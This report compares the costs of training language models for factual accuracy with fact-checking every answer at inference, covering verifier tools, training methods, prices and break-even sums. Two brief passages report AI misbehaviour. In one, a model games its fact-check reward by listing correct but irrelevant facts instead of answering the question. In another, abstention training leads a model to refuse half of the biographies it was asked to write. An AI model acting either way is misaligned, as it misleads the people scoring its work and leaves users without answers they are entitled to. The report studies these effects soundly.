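# Training fact-checking into a language model or checking every answer: how to compare the costs

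## The two ways to pay for a fact check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements, called hallucinations. A fact check tests the claims in a model's answer against outside evidence, usually by running searches and using a second model to classify each claim as true or false. Every check costs money because of these searches and model runs. A developer can check a limited number of sample answers during training and use the results to change the model so that it makes fewer false claims unaided. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and check each answer when a user asks for it. The developer pays for training once and can amortize the cost, or spread it over many later uses, but has to pay for checking at the time of use again with every answer. Which option is cheaper depends on how many questions users ask and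 how much of the checking the training replaces.

### How a fact check works

Most automatic fact checks of longer answers follow the same steps. A model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are statements that can be checked one at a time. The system then retrieves documents for each claim from a search engine or a stored collection. A model called the verifier labels each claim by whether the documents support or contradict it, and the system combines the labels into a score for the whole answer.

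An answer about a fictional lighthouse might read, "Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871 and stands 34 metres tall. Ellen Marsh, who kept it from 1902, was the first woman to keep a lighthouse in the county. It is among the loveliest on the coast." The splitting model drops the last sentence because it is an opinion, and splits the rest into four claims.

| Atomic claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
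|---|---|---|
| Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. | A county history gives 1871. | Supported |
| Carrow Point lighthouse stands 34 metres tall. | A register of lighthouses gives 24 metres. | Contradicted |
| Ellen Marsh kept Carrow Point lighthouse from 1902. | A staff list names her from 1902. | Supported |
| Ellen Marsh was the first woman to keep a lighthouse in the county. | No document mentions the point. | No evidence |

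*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires each claim split from a sentence to follow from that sentence, make sense on its own, be objectively testable, and have a level of detail that suits the verifier. For example, "Who kept it from 1902" doesn't make sense on its own until the model replaces "who" and "it" with the names of the keeper and the lighthouse.

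The lighthouse answer's score depends on the scoring rule. Factual precision is the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports, which here is two out of four, or 50%. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) leaves out claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, which makes the score two out of three. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) does not split the answer into claims. Its verifier compares the whole answer with the retrieved documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The lighthouse answer gets 0. With the height corrected, it would get 1, although nothing supports the claim about the first woman keeper.

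Fact checks are good but imperfect wherever the developer uses them, because verifiers make mistakes and some cases have no clear answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each a statement paired with a document that may or may not support it. They judged 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and found wrong labels on a further 6.7%. Two annotators who reviewed the 344 most doubtful cases initially agreed on only 52.4% of them.

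### In training or at each answer

Training uses the verdicts as labels or rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Developers use three main methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Developers can use fact checks to choose these examples, for instance by keeping the most accurate of several sampled answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred answer is the one with the better fact-check score.

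In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model generates new answers, called rollouts, during training, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The checks have to run during training because they score answers that the current version of the model has just produced.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues gave an early demonstration of training for factuality with DPO in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the scores into preference pairs. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the share of correct claims about people outside the training set rose from 70.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 89.5% with DPO. They needed the scoring "only at training time"; the trained model answered without search.

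A later Meta study, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), used the same fact check in all three methods. It started from a small Llama model whose factual precision averaged 45.0% over six benchmarks. SFT raised precision to 55.9%. Adding DPO raised it to 67.8%, and adding online RL instead raised it to 68.1%. However, a judge model preferred the DPO-trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, against 54.4% for online RL, where the reward also included a comparison of overall quality. That comparison matters because a model can raise its fact-check score without giving a more useful answer. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was, and the model said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

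At inference, when the model answers a user, the system checks the answer. It can then delete a bad claim, rewrite it from the evidence or withhold the answer. In the lighthouse example, it would replace 34 metres with 24. The check uses current evidence about the user's exact question, which earlier training cannot do. But the operator pays for a check on every answer, and the user has to wait for it. The standard version of the check that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used took about two minutes per answer, and they had to rebuild it to run in under five seconds.

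### A habit or particular facts

Training might teach a model the habit of asserting what it knows and otherwise abstaining (saying that it does not know), or it might store particular facts in the weights, such as the height of a lighthouse. Most factuality training aims at the habit, partly because a verdict that an answer is wrong doesn't supply the right one. For example, a low score for "34 metres" doesn't reveal that the lighthouse is 24 metres tall.

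Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by online RL with their all-or-nothing score, which also gave full marks for "I don't know", and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When the prompt allowed abstention, wrong answers fell from 71.2% of the questions to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2%. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy hardly changed, from 20.2% to 20.6%. The training had added almost no facts but had taught the model to stop guessing, with a modest loss of right answers (under 15% in relative terms).

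Trying to teach facts by ordinary supervised fine-tuning can backfire. Becker and colleagues point out that example answers show the model how to respond but may include facts the model doesn't know, so it learns to produce plausible claims beyond its knowledge. They rewrote training answers to remove every claim that the original model could not consistently recall. On a test of 500 real-world entities, training on the rewritten answers raised the supported share of claims from 76.6% to 84.2% but reduced the number of supported claims from 8,059 to 6,157. On a second test, the trained model refused to write 252 of 500 biographies. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes excessive caution as a general risk of training models to abstain, since they may decline questions they could have answered.

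In the same experiment, Becker's group also built a version on fact checks. They let the model write its own training answers, checked them against Wikipedia and kept the supported claims. The supported share was 80.1%, lower than with the recall test, but the model gave 7,842 supported claims, far more than the cautious version. A buyer of training who looks only at the percentage would miss this difference in the number of claims.

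A model can be trained to store particular facts, but this takes a large amount of different material. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) generated about 4 billion words of study text from the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 obscure questions. A small Llama model trained on this text answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 16% after training on the plain pages. When the researchers used 4 and 16 times as many pages, recall dropped substantially, and they had to change the training recipe to recover it. To cover all of Wikipedia, they generated a trillion tokens (word fragments). *AFCS* (2026), which tests another way of generating fact-rich text, reports gains of 0.9 to 8.05 percentage points on four factual tests after training on 20 billion tokens.

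Training a model on new facts can also make it forget earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when each round of training repeated a single statement, and 46% when each round used 24 varied examples. How well the model retained an old fact depended on how the researchers trained the later ones, which complicates regular updates.

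The distinction between habit and facts is less sharp in large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete a fact in its original Wikipedia passage and whether they could answer separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Training that improved recall would therefore produce new correct answers without adding any facts. In the PopQA experiment, best-guess scores stayed flat, which gives no sign that training on verdicts improved recall, though that model was much smaller.

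Whether training teaches a habit or stores a fact affects the cost comparison through coverage and staleness. Coverage is the share of real queries, weighted by how often users ask them, whose answers the training improves. A habit can carry over to questions that nobody checked during training, as it did for people outside the training set of Tian and colleagues, while a stored fact helps only with questions that depend on it. Staleness occurs when an answer that was right at training time becomes wrong because the world has changed. The name of a lighthouse's current keeper can go stale in this way, unlike the year the lighthouse opened. A habit of abstaining when unsure should last longer, but it doesn't help when the model confidently recalls something that used to be true.

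### The basic sum

The break-even volume is the number of queries after which training has paid for itself. It equals the upfront cost divided by the saving per query. The upfront cost is everything the developer spends on checks, generation, training and testing before the trained model answers its first user. The saving per query is the average amount the developer no longer spends on checking an answer. If training costs $1,000 and saves one cent a query, the break-even volume is 100,000 queries. The developer would lose $500 on the training if the service closed after 50,000 queries and gain $9,000 if it reached a million.

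Four quantities complicate the sum:

- Coverage lowers the average saving. If the training lets the developer drop the check on only half of the queries, the one cent shrinks to half a cent and the break-even volume doubles to 200,000.
- Residual error is what remains wrong after training, counted either in claims or in whole answers. A developer who cannot accept those errors has to go on checking some answers, and pays for both the training and the checks.
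- Staleness adds new errors as time passes, even if the model was accurate on its first day.
- Retraining removes stale answers but brings back part of the upfront cost. If it falls due before the service reaches its break-even volume, the first round of training never repays its cost.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 factual queries a day, a full check costs $0.05 per answer, and training costs $20,000. These are round assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and measured prices vary widely. Checking every answer would cost $5,000 a day. If training made every check unnecessary, it would repay its cost in four days, or 400,000 queries.

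The four-day estimate is the most favourable case, and it compares two services of different quality. After the best training run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, about 32% of the model's claims were still unsupported, and an operator who stopped checking would pass them all on to users. If the operator kept checking half of the answers, the average saving would fall to $0.025 a query, and the training would repay its cost after eight days, or 800,000 queries.

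## What one fact check costs

Search services charge a fee per query. Providers of language models charge by the token, usually more for a token the model writes than for one it reads. The cost of checking one answer is therefore:

(searches × search fee) + (tokens read × reading price) + (tokens written × writing price)

Recording the waiting time separately is simpler than converting it into dollars, because a second of delay matters more in a live chat than in a document someone will open tomorrow.

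### Pricing a long answer

FActScore and VeriScore are two widely used checking tools. FActScore follows the usual steps of splitting, retrieving and judging, and originally took its evidence from a Wikipedia page. VeriScore goes through the answer sentence by sentence, extracts only the claims that outside evidence could settle, and runs a web search for each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran both tools on the same 50 long answers in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which develops a cheaper way to score answers during training. Both tools used the same open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for splitting and judging, so the differences in cost come from the tools' designs.

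For each answer, VeriScore ran an average of 33 searches, read 334,000 tokens and wrote 3,400. FActScore ran 52 searches but read only 57,000 tokens and wrote 5,900. VeriScore reads so many tokens because it gives the model the whole answer again with every sentence, and a separate set of search results with every claim.

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the search price of Serper, a service that supplies Google results for $0.75 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the searches for one answer cost 2.4 cents with VeriScore and 3.9 cents with FActScore.

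Token prices vary much more. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid $0.042 per million tokens for Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. On one of their tests, GPT-5.5, a large OpenAI model, cost nearly fifty times as much as Jev. The table below assumes three round token prices, not taken from any provider's price list, and adds the Serper fee. An estimate for a real service should use its provider's current prices.

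| Assumed price per million tokens (read / written) | One VeriScore check | One FActScore check |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.06 | $0.05 |
| $1 / $4 | $0.37 | $0.12 |
| $5 / $20 | $1.76 | $0.44 |

When tokens are cheap, VeriScore and FActScore cost almost the same, and search fees make up a large part of both bills. VeriScore costs four times as much as FActScore when tokens are expensive. But if the search fee were ten times higher and tokens stayed at the lowest price, VeriScore would be cheaper, at about 28 cents compared with about 40 cents for FActScore.

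VeriScore runs one search per claim, so 33 searches cover about 33 claims. At the middle prices in the table, each claim costs about 1.1 cents to check. The lighthouse answer in the previous section has four claims, so checking it would cost about 4.6 cents. The illustrative deployment assumes $0.05 per check, which is reasonable for a short paragraph at these prices but low for a page-long answer. If all 100,000 daily queries produced answers as long as those in the test, checking them would cost about $37,000 a day instead of $5,000.

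An operator can also run the verifier on its own hardware and pay for processor time instead of tokens. Li and colleagues used two H100s, which are high-end Nvidia chips. When VeriScore made its calls one after another, an answer took 234.5 seconds. With up to 100 calls at once, the average fell to 10.9 seconds, with almost the same number of searches and tokens. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, another round assumption, and the pair works on one answer at a time, the chips cost 39 cents per answer in the slow arrangement and 1.8 cents in the fast one. Search fees bring the fast version to about 4 cents. An operator gets that price only with enough traffic to keep the chips busy, since it pays for idle hours too.

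### What human checking costs

Researchers judge the automatic tools against human checkers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) paid three university students $15 an hour to label 786 claims from 18 biographies written by language models. The students could search the whole internet, and the work took about ten hours. If each student worked for ten hours, the labels cost $450, or $25 per biography and 57 cents per claim. If the ten hours were the total for all three, the cost was about $8 per biography, but this seems less likely because each judgement would have taken only 15 seconds on average.

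Even with three people, some verdicts remained uncertain. The students all agreed on 685 of the 786 claims, or 87%. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disagreements and traced only 24% to mistakes by the students. Most of the others came from ambiguous claims or differences in how strict the students were. For example, the students disagreed about whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" when the sources said that he had defended it against invaders. An automatic tool can't fully match human judgement on claims like this, because people disagree about them.

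### More searches do not guarantee better verdicts

SAFE, a checking tool that relies on Google searches, is one of the most thorough designs. A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, decides whether it is relevant, writes five search queries in turn and gives a verdict. Including the five searches, this takes up to 13 calls per claim. Zhao and colleagues, who did not run calls in parallel, found that checking a biography cost $0.49 and took 28.7 minutes. SAFE agreed with the majority of the students on 84.5% of the claims.

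Their own tool, BAFE, is cheaper because it limits web searches. It compares every claim with a Wikipedia page, accepts those the page supports, and runs one Google query for each of the rest. BAFE cost $0.067 per biography, took 7.2 minutes and agreed with the students on 89.3% of the claims. FActScore, which used only the Wikipedia page, cost $0.021 and took 40 seconds, but agreed with the students on only 70.0%. It marked true claims as unsupported when the evidence was on another page.

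Extra searches can mislead a verifier. For example, a biography correctly stated that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's five queries kept returning the same line about "50 nominations", a figure covering many different awards, and SAFE rejected the claim. BAFE ran one query, kept the titles of the search results along with the excerpts, and found the right number.

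The comparison has some limits. Zhao and colleagues tested their own tool on only 18 answers, all biographies, which Wikipedia covers well. Their dollar figures come from OpenAI's and Serper's prices, so they may leave out the cost of running the open Llama model that does BAFE's Wikipedia step. BAFE's advantage over SAFE is 38 claims.

A raw agreement rate can also make a tool look better than it is. If 80% of the claims in a test are true, a tool that accepts everything scores 80% without catching any errors. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that expose this problem. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims, with 100 as a perfect score. The false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that the tool accepts. The table gives the paper's results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. The search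 counts are averages over this set and a second one.

| Tool | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

SAFE ran by far the most searches and accepted the most unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8, a large Anthropic model, judged the answers without searching and outscored every older search-based tool. It did worse on the second set, with a macro-F1 of 65.1, and accepted 69% of the unsupported claims. A search-free check by a strong model may therefore be a sensible low-cost option for familiar subjects, but it can't verify claims about events after the model's training.

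Every tool in the table accepted at least a third of the unsupported claims, so a fair comparison with training must include the errors the checks miss.

### Faster and smaller verifiers

VeriFastScore, by Rajendhran and colleagues, makes fewer model calls than VeriScore. For an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge the claims. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then gives all the results and the answer to a specially trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lists the claims and their verdicts in a single call. Search fees fall from 1.7 cents to 1.05 cents per answer. The model reads roughly 5,000 tokens and writes about 300, so at $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, the whole check would cost about 1.7 cents, including searches.

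Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but the average times they give work out to a speedup of about 4.5. VeriScore took 104.4 seconds, with 21.4 for searches and 83.0 for model calls. VeriFastScore took 23.0 seconds, with 13.5 for searches and 9.5 for model calls.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the speedup for each answer and then averaged the speedups. Suppose one answer goes from 100 seconds to 10, a tenfold speedup, and another from 60 seconds to 20, a threefold speedup. The average speedup is 6.5, but the total time falls from 160 seconds to 30, a speedup of only 5.3. The reported speedups for the separate stages fit this explanation because they are also larger than the ratios of the average times. An operator deciding how much hardware to buy should use 4.5, because the number of machines needed depends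 on total processing time.

The faster tool also loses some accuracy. With its normal sentence-level searches, VeriFastScore reproduced both the claim and the verdict for 66% of VeriScore's claims. It gave a different verdict on 17.6% and missed 15%. Its overall scores for answers still correlated well with VeriScore's, at 0.80, where 1 is perfect. That may be enough for ranking models or scoring training examples, where some errors average out, but it is less reassuring for a user who needs to know which sentence in a single answer is wrong.

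The first author also checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found that 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong. About three quarters of those errors were false claims marked as supported. In 29% of the answers, the tool left out at least one claim. Omitted claims reach the user unchecked, and the 8.5% error rate doesn't include them.

MiniCheck, a tool from 2024, uses a small model to check whole sentences against a document, without splitting them into claims. Small verifiers like this cost little to run, but they work best when the claim is explicit and complete.

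Song and colleagues found that a cheap verifier without that help can do no better than guessing. They tested whether models could spot factual errors in peer reviews, which are experts' comments on research papers. A comment such as "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper tests only one. The researchers scored each model by how often it rated a correct comment above a mistaken one, so guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. On reviews of papers about language technology, Jev scored 49.9 at 2% of GPT-5.5's cost. GPT-5.5's score was also weak, at 63.2.

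PremiseCheck gives GPT-5.5 and Jev the parts of the work that suit them. GPT-5.5 rewrites the short comment as explicit statements without reading the paper. Jev then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score. The cheapest version scored 63.1 at a quarter of GPT-5.5's cost and in less than half the time. The Jev calls cost only $0.0015 per comment, even though Jev rereads the paper for each statement.

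The saving was smaller in other fields. On reviews of machine-learning and natural-science papers, the cheapest version scored about two to three points below GPT-5.5, although the differences were not statistically significant. Matching GPT-5.5 on these reviews required a version that cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 alone. PremiseCheck also starts with the relevant paper, while a check on a chatbot's answer has to find its evidence first, so these results are little help in estimating the cost of searching.

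### Verifiers that decide when to search

EAVer and OpenFC each train a small model to control the search. EAVer, from Zheng and colleagues, groups the claims in an answer by subject. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise, it runs a focused search and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it can reuse to check later claims. In the lighthouse example, one search about Ellen Marsh could provide evidence for both claims about her.

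This brought the average down to 3.1 searches per answer, about 80% fewer than VeriFastScore. At Serper's fee, those searches would cost about a quarter of a cent. That figure excludes model use, which an operator would have to add. Without the grouping, the model produced and read nearly twice as much text per answer, 4,821 tokens instead of 2,474.

The model's confidence is an imperfect guide to its accuracy. On one test, EAVer gave the right verdict on 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. The researchers suggest that medium-confidence claims often look familiar and lead to broad, unhelpful searches, while obscure names lead to precise ones.

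OpenFC (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checks one claim at a time. An 8-billion-parameter model chooses whether to search, open a page or stop, with a limit of 30 actions. During training, the researchers gave it a bonus for reaching the right verdict with fewer actions, but no bonus for stopping after three or fewer, so that it would not learn to skip the evidence. It can also answer that the evidence conflicts or is insufficient. Most of the tools for long answers don't distinguish these cases from an unsupported claim.

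OpenFC's average accuracy over six sets of claims was 70.4%. The claims included scientific, numerical and recent ones, and the researchers blocked professional fact-checking sites so that the model could not look up a published verdict. This is a harder test than checking biographies against Wikipedia. OpenFC could also be expensive to run, because an answer with 23 claims could trigger up to 690 actions if it checked every claim separately. It makes more sense for a single important claim than for every sentence of a long answer.

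Both tools must be trained, as must VeriFastScore, whose model took one to two days to train on four A100 chips. An operator that builds its own verifier therefore has an upfront cost even if it never changes the model that answers users.

### Retrieving first instead of checking afterwards

The system can also retrieve outside documents before the model answers and give them to it along with the question. This can take a single search, however many claims the answer makes, and it doesn't need a separate verifier.

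*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens different methods used on 500 questions about the files of a fictional company. Three methods that retrieved documents in a single step used about 4,900 to 6,500 tokens per question. One of these, BM25, is a long-established method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and it used 5,800. An agent that searched through folders and opened files step by step used 226,000 tokens per question in the smallest collection and 343,000 in a collection of 21,614 documents.

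The agent's extra reading brought little benefit. With 1,144 documents, it scored 77.4 out of 100 for correct and complete answers, against 74.7 for BM25. With all 511,959 documents, it scored 30.7, against 50.5 for BM25. With the full set, the agent ran out of its 80 permitted model calls on 31% of the questions, but its accuracy also fell on questions where it stayed within the limit.

Whether training looks worthwhile depends heavily on the alternative, and a developer who compares it only with the most expensive one will overstate the saving. At the assumed price of $1 per million tokens, BM25's 5,800 tokens cost about 0.6 cents, and a web search would add less than 0.1 cents. In the illustrative deployment, which assumes 100,000 queries a day and a $20,000 training cost, retrieving first would cost about $655 a day. Training that made retrieval unnecessary would repay its cost in about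 a month. It would take four days if it replaced a $0.05 check, and less than one day if it replaced the file-searching agent.

The one-month payback estimate is rough, and the real payback would take longer. The 5,800 tokens include the work of answering the question, some of which the trained model would still have to do, so training would save less than the estimate assumes. The questions were also about private company files, and training on general fact checks wouldn't teach a model what those files contain. The token counts are useful for pricing a service that retrieves from the web, but the accuracy scores may not apply to it.

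Retrieving documents before answering also gives less assurance than checking the answer afterward. The search may return the wrong document, or the model may add a claim that none of the documents supports, and nothing tests the finished answer. An operator that needs a verdict on each claim still has to pay for a separate check, although the verifier could save on searches by reusing the same documents.

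### The methods side by side

The costs in the table below cover different amounts of work. Zhao and colleagues' biographies contained about 44 claims each, while OpenFC checks a single claim and half of the language-technology review comments had 17 words or fewer. Dividing by the number of claims compares the tools for long answers more fairly. SAFE cost about 1.1 cents per claim and BAFE about 0.15 cents, while VeriFastScore would cost less than 0.1 cents at the assumed token prices. Checking a one-claim answer could therefore cost a cent or less, even with a tool that costs 50 cents per biography.

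"Assumed prices" means $1 per million tokens read, $4 per million tokens written and $0.75 per 1,000 searches. The last column gives agreement with human labels where possible, and otherwise a different measure, identified by name. A dash means the data is missing.

| Method | What it checks | Cost | Delay | Agreement with humans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three human checkers | Biography, about 44 claims | About $25, if each worked ten hours | About 33 minutes per checker | Unanimous on 87% of claims | Zhao and colleagues |
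| FActScore | Same biographies | $0.021 | 40 seconds | 70.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| SAFE | Same biographies | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes | 84.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| BAFE | Same biographies | $0.067 | 7.2 minutes | 89.3% | Zhao and colleagues |
| VeriScore | Long answer, about 33 claims | $0.37 at assumed prices | 10.9 seconds with parallel calls | — | Li and colleagues |
| VeriFastScore | Long answer, about 23 claims | About $0.02 at assumed prices | 23 seconds | 91.5% of verdicts correct, by one author's review | Rajendhran and colleagues |
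| MiniCheck | Sentence against a supplied document | — | — | — | Rajendhran and colleagues |
| PremiseCheck, cheapest form | Review comment against a supplied paper | 25% of GPT-5.5's cost | 45% of GPT-5.5's time | Ranking score of 63.1, where 50 is chance | Song and colleagues |
| EAVer | Long answer | 3.1 searches, plus model use | — | Macro-F1 of 74.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| OpenFC | Single claim | Up to 30 actions, plus model use | — | 70.4% accuracy on benchmark labels | Wang, Qiu and colleagues |
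| Retrieving first with BM25 | No check; answers one question | About $0.006 at assumed prices, before any search fee | — | — | Wang, Xu and colleagues |

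## What the training run costs

A developer who trains a model on fact checks buys them in bulk. Published training runs have needed between about 8,000 and 256,000 checked answers each, and the upfront cost (F) covers more than the checks:

- prompts, the questions that the model answers during training
- rollouts, the answers it generates
- fact checks on those answers
- weight updates, the computing that changes the model
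- failed runs, including runs that finish but produce a worse model
- testing before and after training

Prompts cost the least. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta first tried to pick factual questions out of WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, but many of the ones they selected were poor, so they used Llama 4, a larger Meta model, to generate 7,000 new questions. If each question took 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, at assumed prices of $1 and $4 per million tokens, the set cost about $8.

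### Operations and dollars

Engineers often measure training in arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, for each token it reads or generates, a model performs about 2 operations per parameter (one of its weights), a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, about 2 to run the model and 4 to work out how each weight should change.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 16 trillion operations, and training on it takes another 48 trillion. A run with 16,000 such answers needs about a million trillion operations. An H100 would finish in just under three hours if it sustained 100 trillion operations a second, which is a cautious assumption because it is about a tenth of the chip's peak rating. At the assumed price of $3 an hour, the run would cost less than $9.

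Checking the same answers takes far more computing. VeriScore processed about 334,000 tokens per answer when Li and colleagues measured it. If a verifier with 70 billion parameters processes that much, one check takes about 700 times as many operations as generating the answer and training on it. Software that avoids reprocessing repeated text would narrow the gap, but checks would still make up most of the computing.

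Dollars are a better unit than operation counts for comparing training with live checking, because they also cover search fees, staff and idle chips. Operation counts are useful for comparing models of different sizes or testing whether a reported training time is plausible. The estimates below assume round figures of $3 per GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) and, for most designs, $0.05 per check.

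### Offline labels

In an offline design, the developer generates and checks all the answers before changing the model. Tian and colleagues did this with a method they called FactTune. Besides the 2,960 biographies in the experiment described earlier, they sampled 5,400 medical answers, six for each of six questions about each of 150 conditions. At $0.05 per check, checking all 8,360 answers would cost $418. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier project that paid about $2,000 for people to annotate 505 biographies. At that rate, human checks of the same 8,360 answers would have cost about $33,000.

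FactTune got many training pairs from each checked answer by pairing it with every other answer to the same question and keeping the pairs whose scores differed. Ten checked biographies of the same person could give up to 45 pairs, and the whole set could give almost 27,000. Because many of these pairs share an answer, they contain less information than the same number of pairs built from separate answers.

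Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims by the model's own confidence, without searches. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, turned each claim into a question, and a small Llama model answered it 20 times. The more often the answers agreed, the higher the score. A biography with 26 claims would need 520 short answers, so a developer would avoid search fees but still pay for a lot of extra generation.

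The Meta team's offline baseline was larger. For 3,000 of their prompts, they sampled and checked ten answers each and kept the most accurate for supervised fine-tuning. For the other 4,000, they again checked ten answers each, then looked for one pair to use in DPO. The two answers had to differ by more than 10 percentage points in factual precision and by no more than about 10% in length. Without the length limit, the model could learn that shorter answers score better.

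The training run required 70,000 checks. The 40,000 checks for DPO produced only 3,700 pairs, so each pair took about eleven checks. At $0.05 each, the 70,000 checks would cost $3,500. At $0.37 each, the earlier estimate for a VeriScore check at middle token prices, they would cost about $26,000.

The weight updates add little to either total. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 8 H100s for supervised fine-tuning and 16 for DPO, and made one pass through the data in each stage. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the rule of thumb gives less than two GPU-hours for DPO, including comparing the model with its earlier version. Even if inefficiency made this stage take ten times as long, it would cost about $40.

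Offline checks can run at any time, so a slow checker doesn't leave expensive training chips idle. The developer can also reuse the verdicts, so a second DPO run with different settings needs no new checks if it uses the same pairs.

### Online reinforcement learning

The Meta team's online run used fewer checks than the offline baseline. It started from the same supervised model, which accounts for 30,000 checks, and then generated four rollouts for each of 4,000 prompts. The 16,000 checks on the rollouts bring the total to 46,000, which would cost $2,300 at $0.05 each.

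Online checks have to finish during the run because the next weight update depends on them. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. To speed it up, the researchers sent all of an answer's sentences to the splitting model together, sent all the claims to the verifier together, and ran the searches in parallel. Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, spread over 32 H100s, did the splitting and verifying.

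The faster check isn't necessarily cheaper. For their final tests, the researchers ran the original VeriScore, with smaller models, on a single H100. At the assumed price, two minutes on one chip costs 10 cents, and five seconds on 32 chips costs about 13 cents if they work on one answer at a time. A busy server handles many answers at once, which lowers the cost per answer, but the developer also pays for the chips while they wait for the next batch.

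The run used another 32 H100s for training and 8 for generation, so the whole system had 72 chips and would cost $216 an hour. The checks would take about 22 hours if they ran one after another at five seconds each. Overlapping them would shorten that time, but generation and weight updates would add to it.

The reward for overall quality required extra computation because, for each rollout, the original 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own answer to the question and then judged whether that answer or the rollout was better. The system therefore generated at least two answers for every one it trained on. Since the original model was also the judge, the system did not need to run a separate copy just to write the comparison answers.

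### Moving the searches ahead of the run

Li and colleagues kept online training but did the searching beforehand. Their method, KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework), starts by sampling eight answers to each prompt from the original model. A small model extracts the claims, and a 72-billion-parameter verifier compares each one with ten passages from a local copy of Wikipedia. The method then removes duplicates and unimportant points from the supported claims, and the rest become a checklist for that prompt. For the lighthouse example, the checklist might include the opening year and the date when Ellen Marsh became keeper.

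The verdicts also provide training data for a truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. During reinforcement learning, one small model compares each rollout with the checklist while the truthfulness model scores the rollout's claims. This avoids searches but is less reliable than checking claims against evidence. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the truthfulness model classified 83% of claims correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false ones.

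Li and colleagues report that preparation took 20 hours on four H100s, or 80 GPU-hours. They also compare a KLCF training step with one that uses FActScore, both on 16 H100s.

| Part of one training step | KLCF | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Scoring them | 127 seconds | 1,056 seconds |
| Weight updates and other work | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Total | 212 seconds | 1,141 seconds |

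Scoring time falls about 8.3-fold, which agrees with the KLCF paper's statement that KLCF's scoring takes 12% as long. The paper also describes the drop in scoring time as 5.4-fold, but that is the drop for the whole step. Scoring still takes 60% of the time in each step.

Li and colleagues use 100 steps as their example, but their settings imply about 413 steps for the 14-billion-parameter model. The run makes two passes through 13,230 prompts, with 64 prompts per step.

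| GPU-hours | KLCF | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 80 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 94 | 507 |
| Total for 100 steps | 174 | 507 |
| 413 steps | 389 | 2,094 |
| Total for 413 steps | 469 | 2,094 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, the 100-step version costs about $520 with KLCF and $1,520 with FActScore. The full run costs about $1,400 with KLCF and $6,300 with FActScore. Each KLCF step uses about 4.1 fewer GPU-hours than a FActScore step, so the savings cover the cost of KLCF's preparation after 20 steps.

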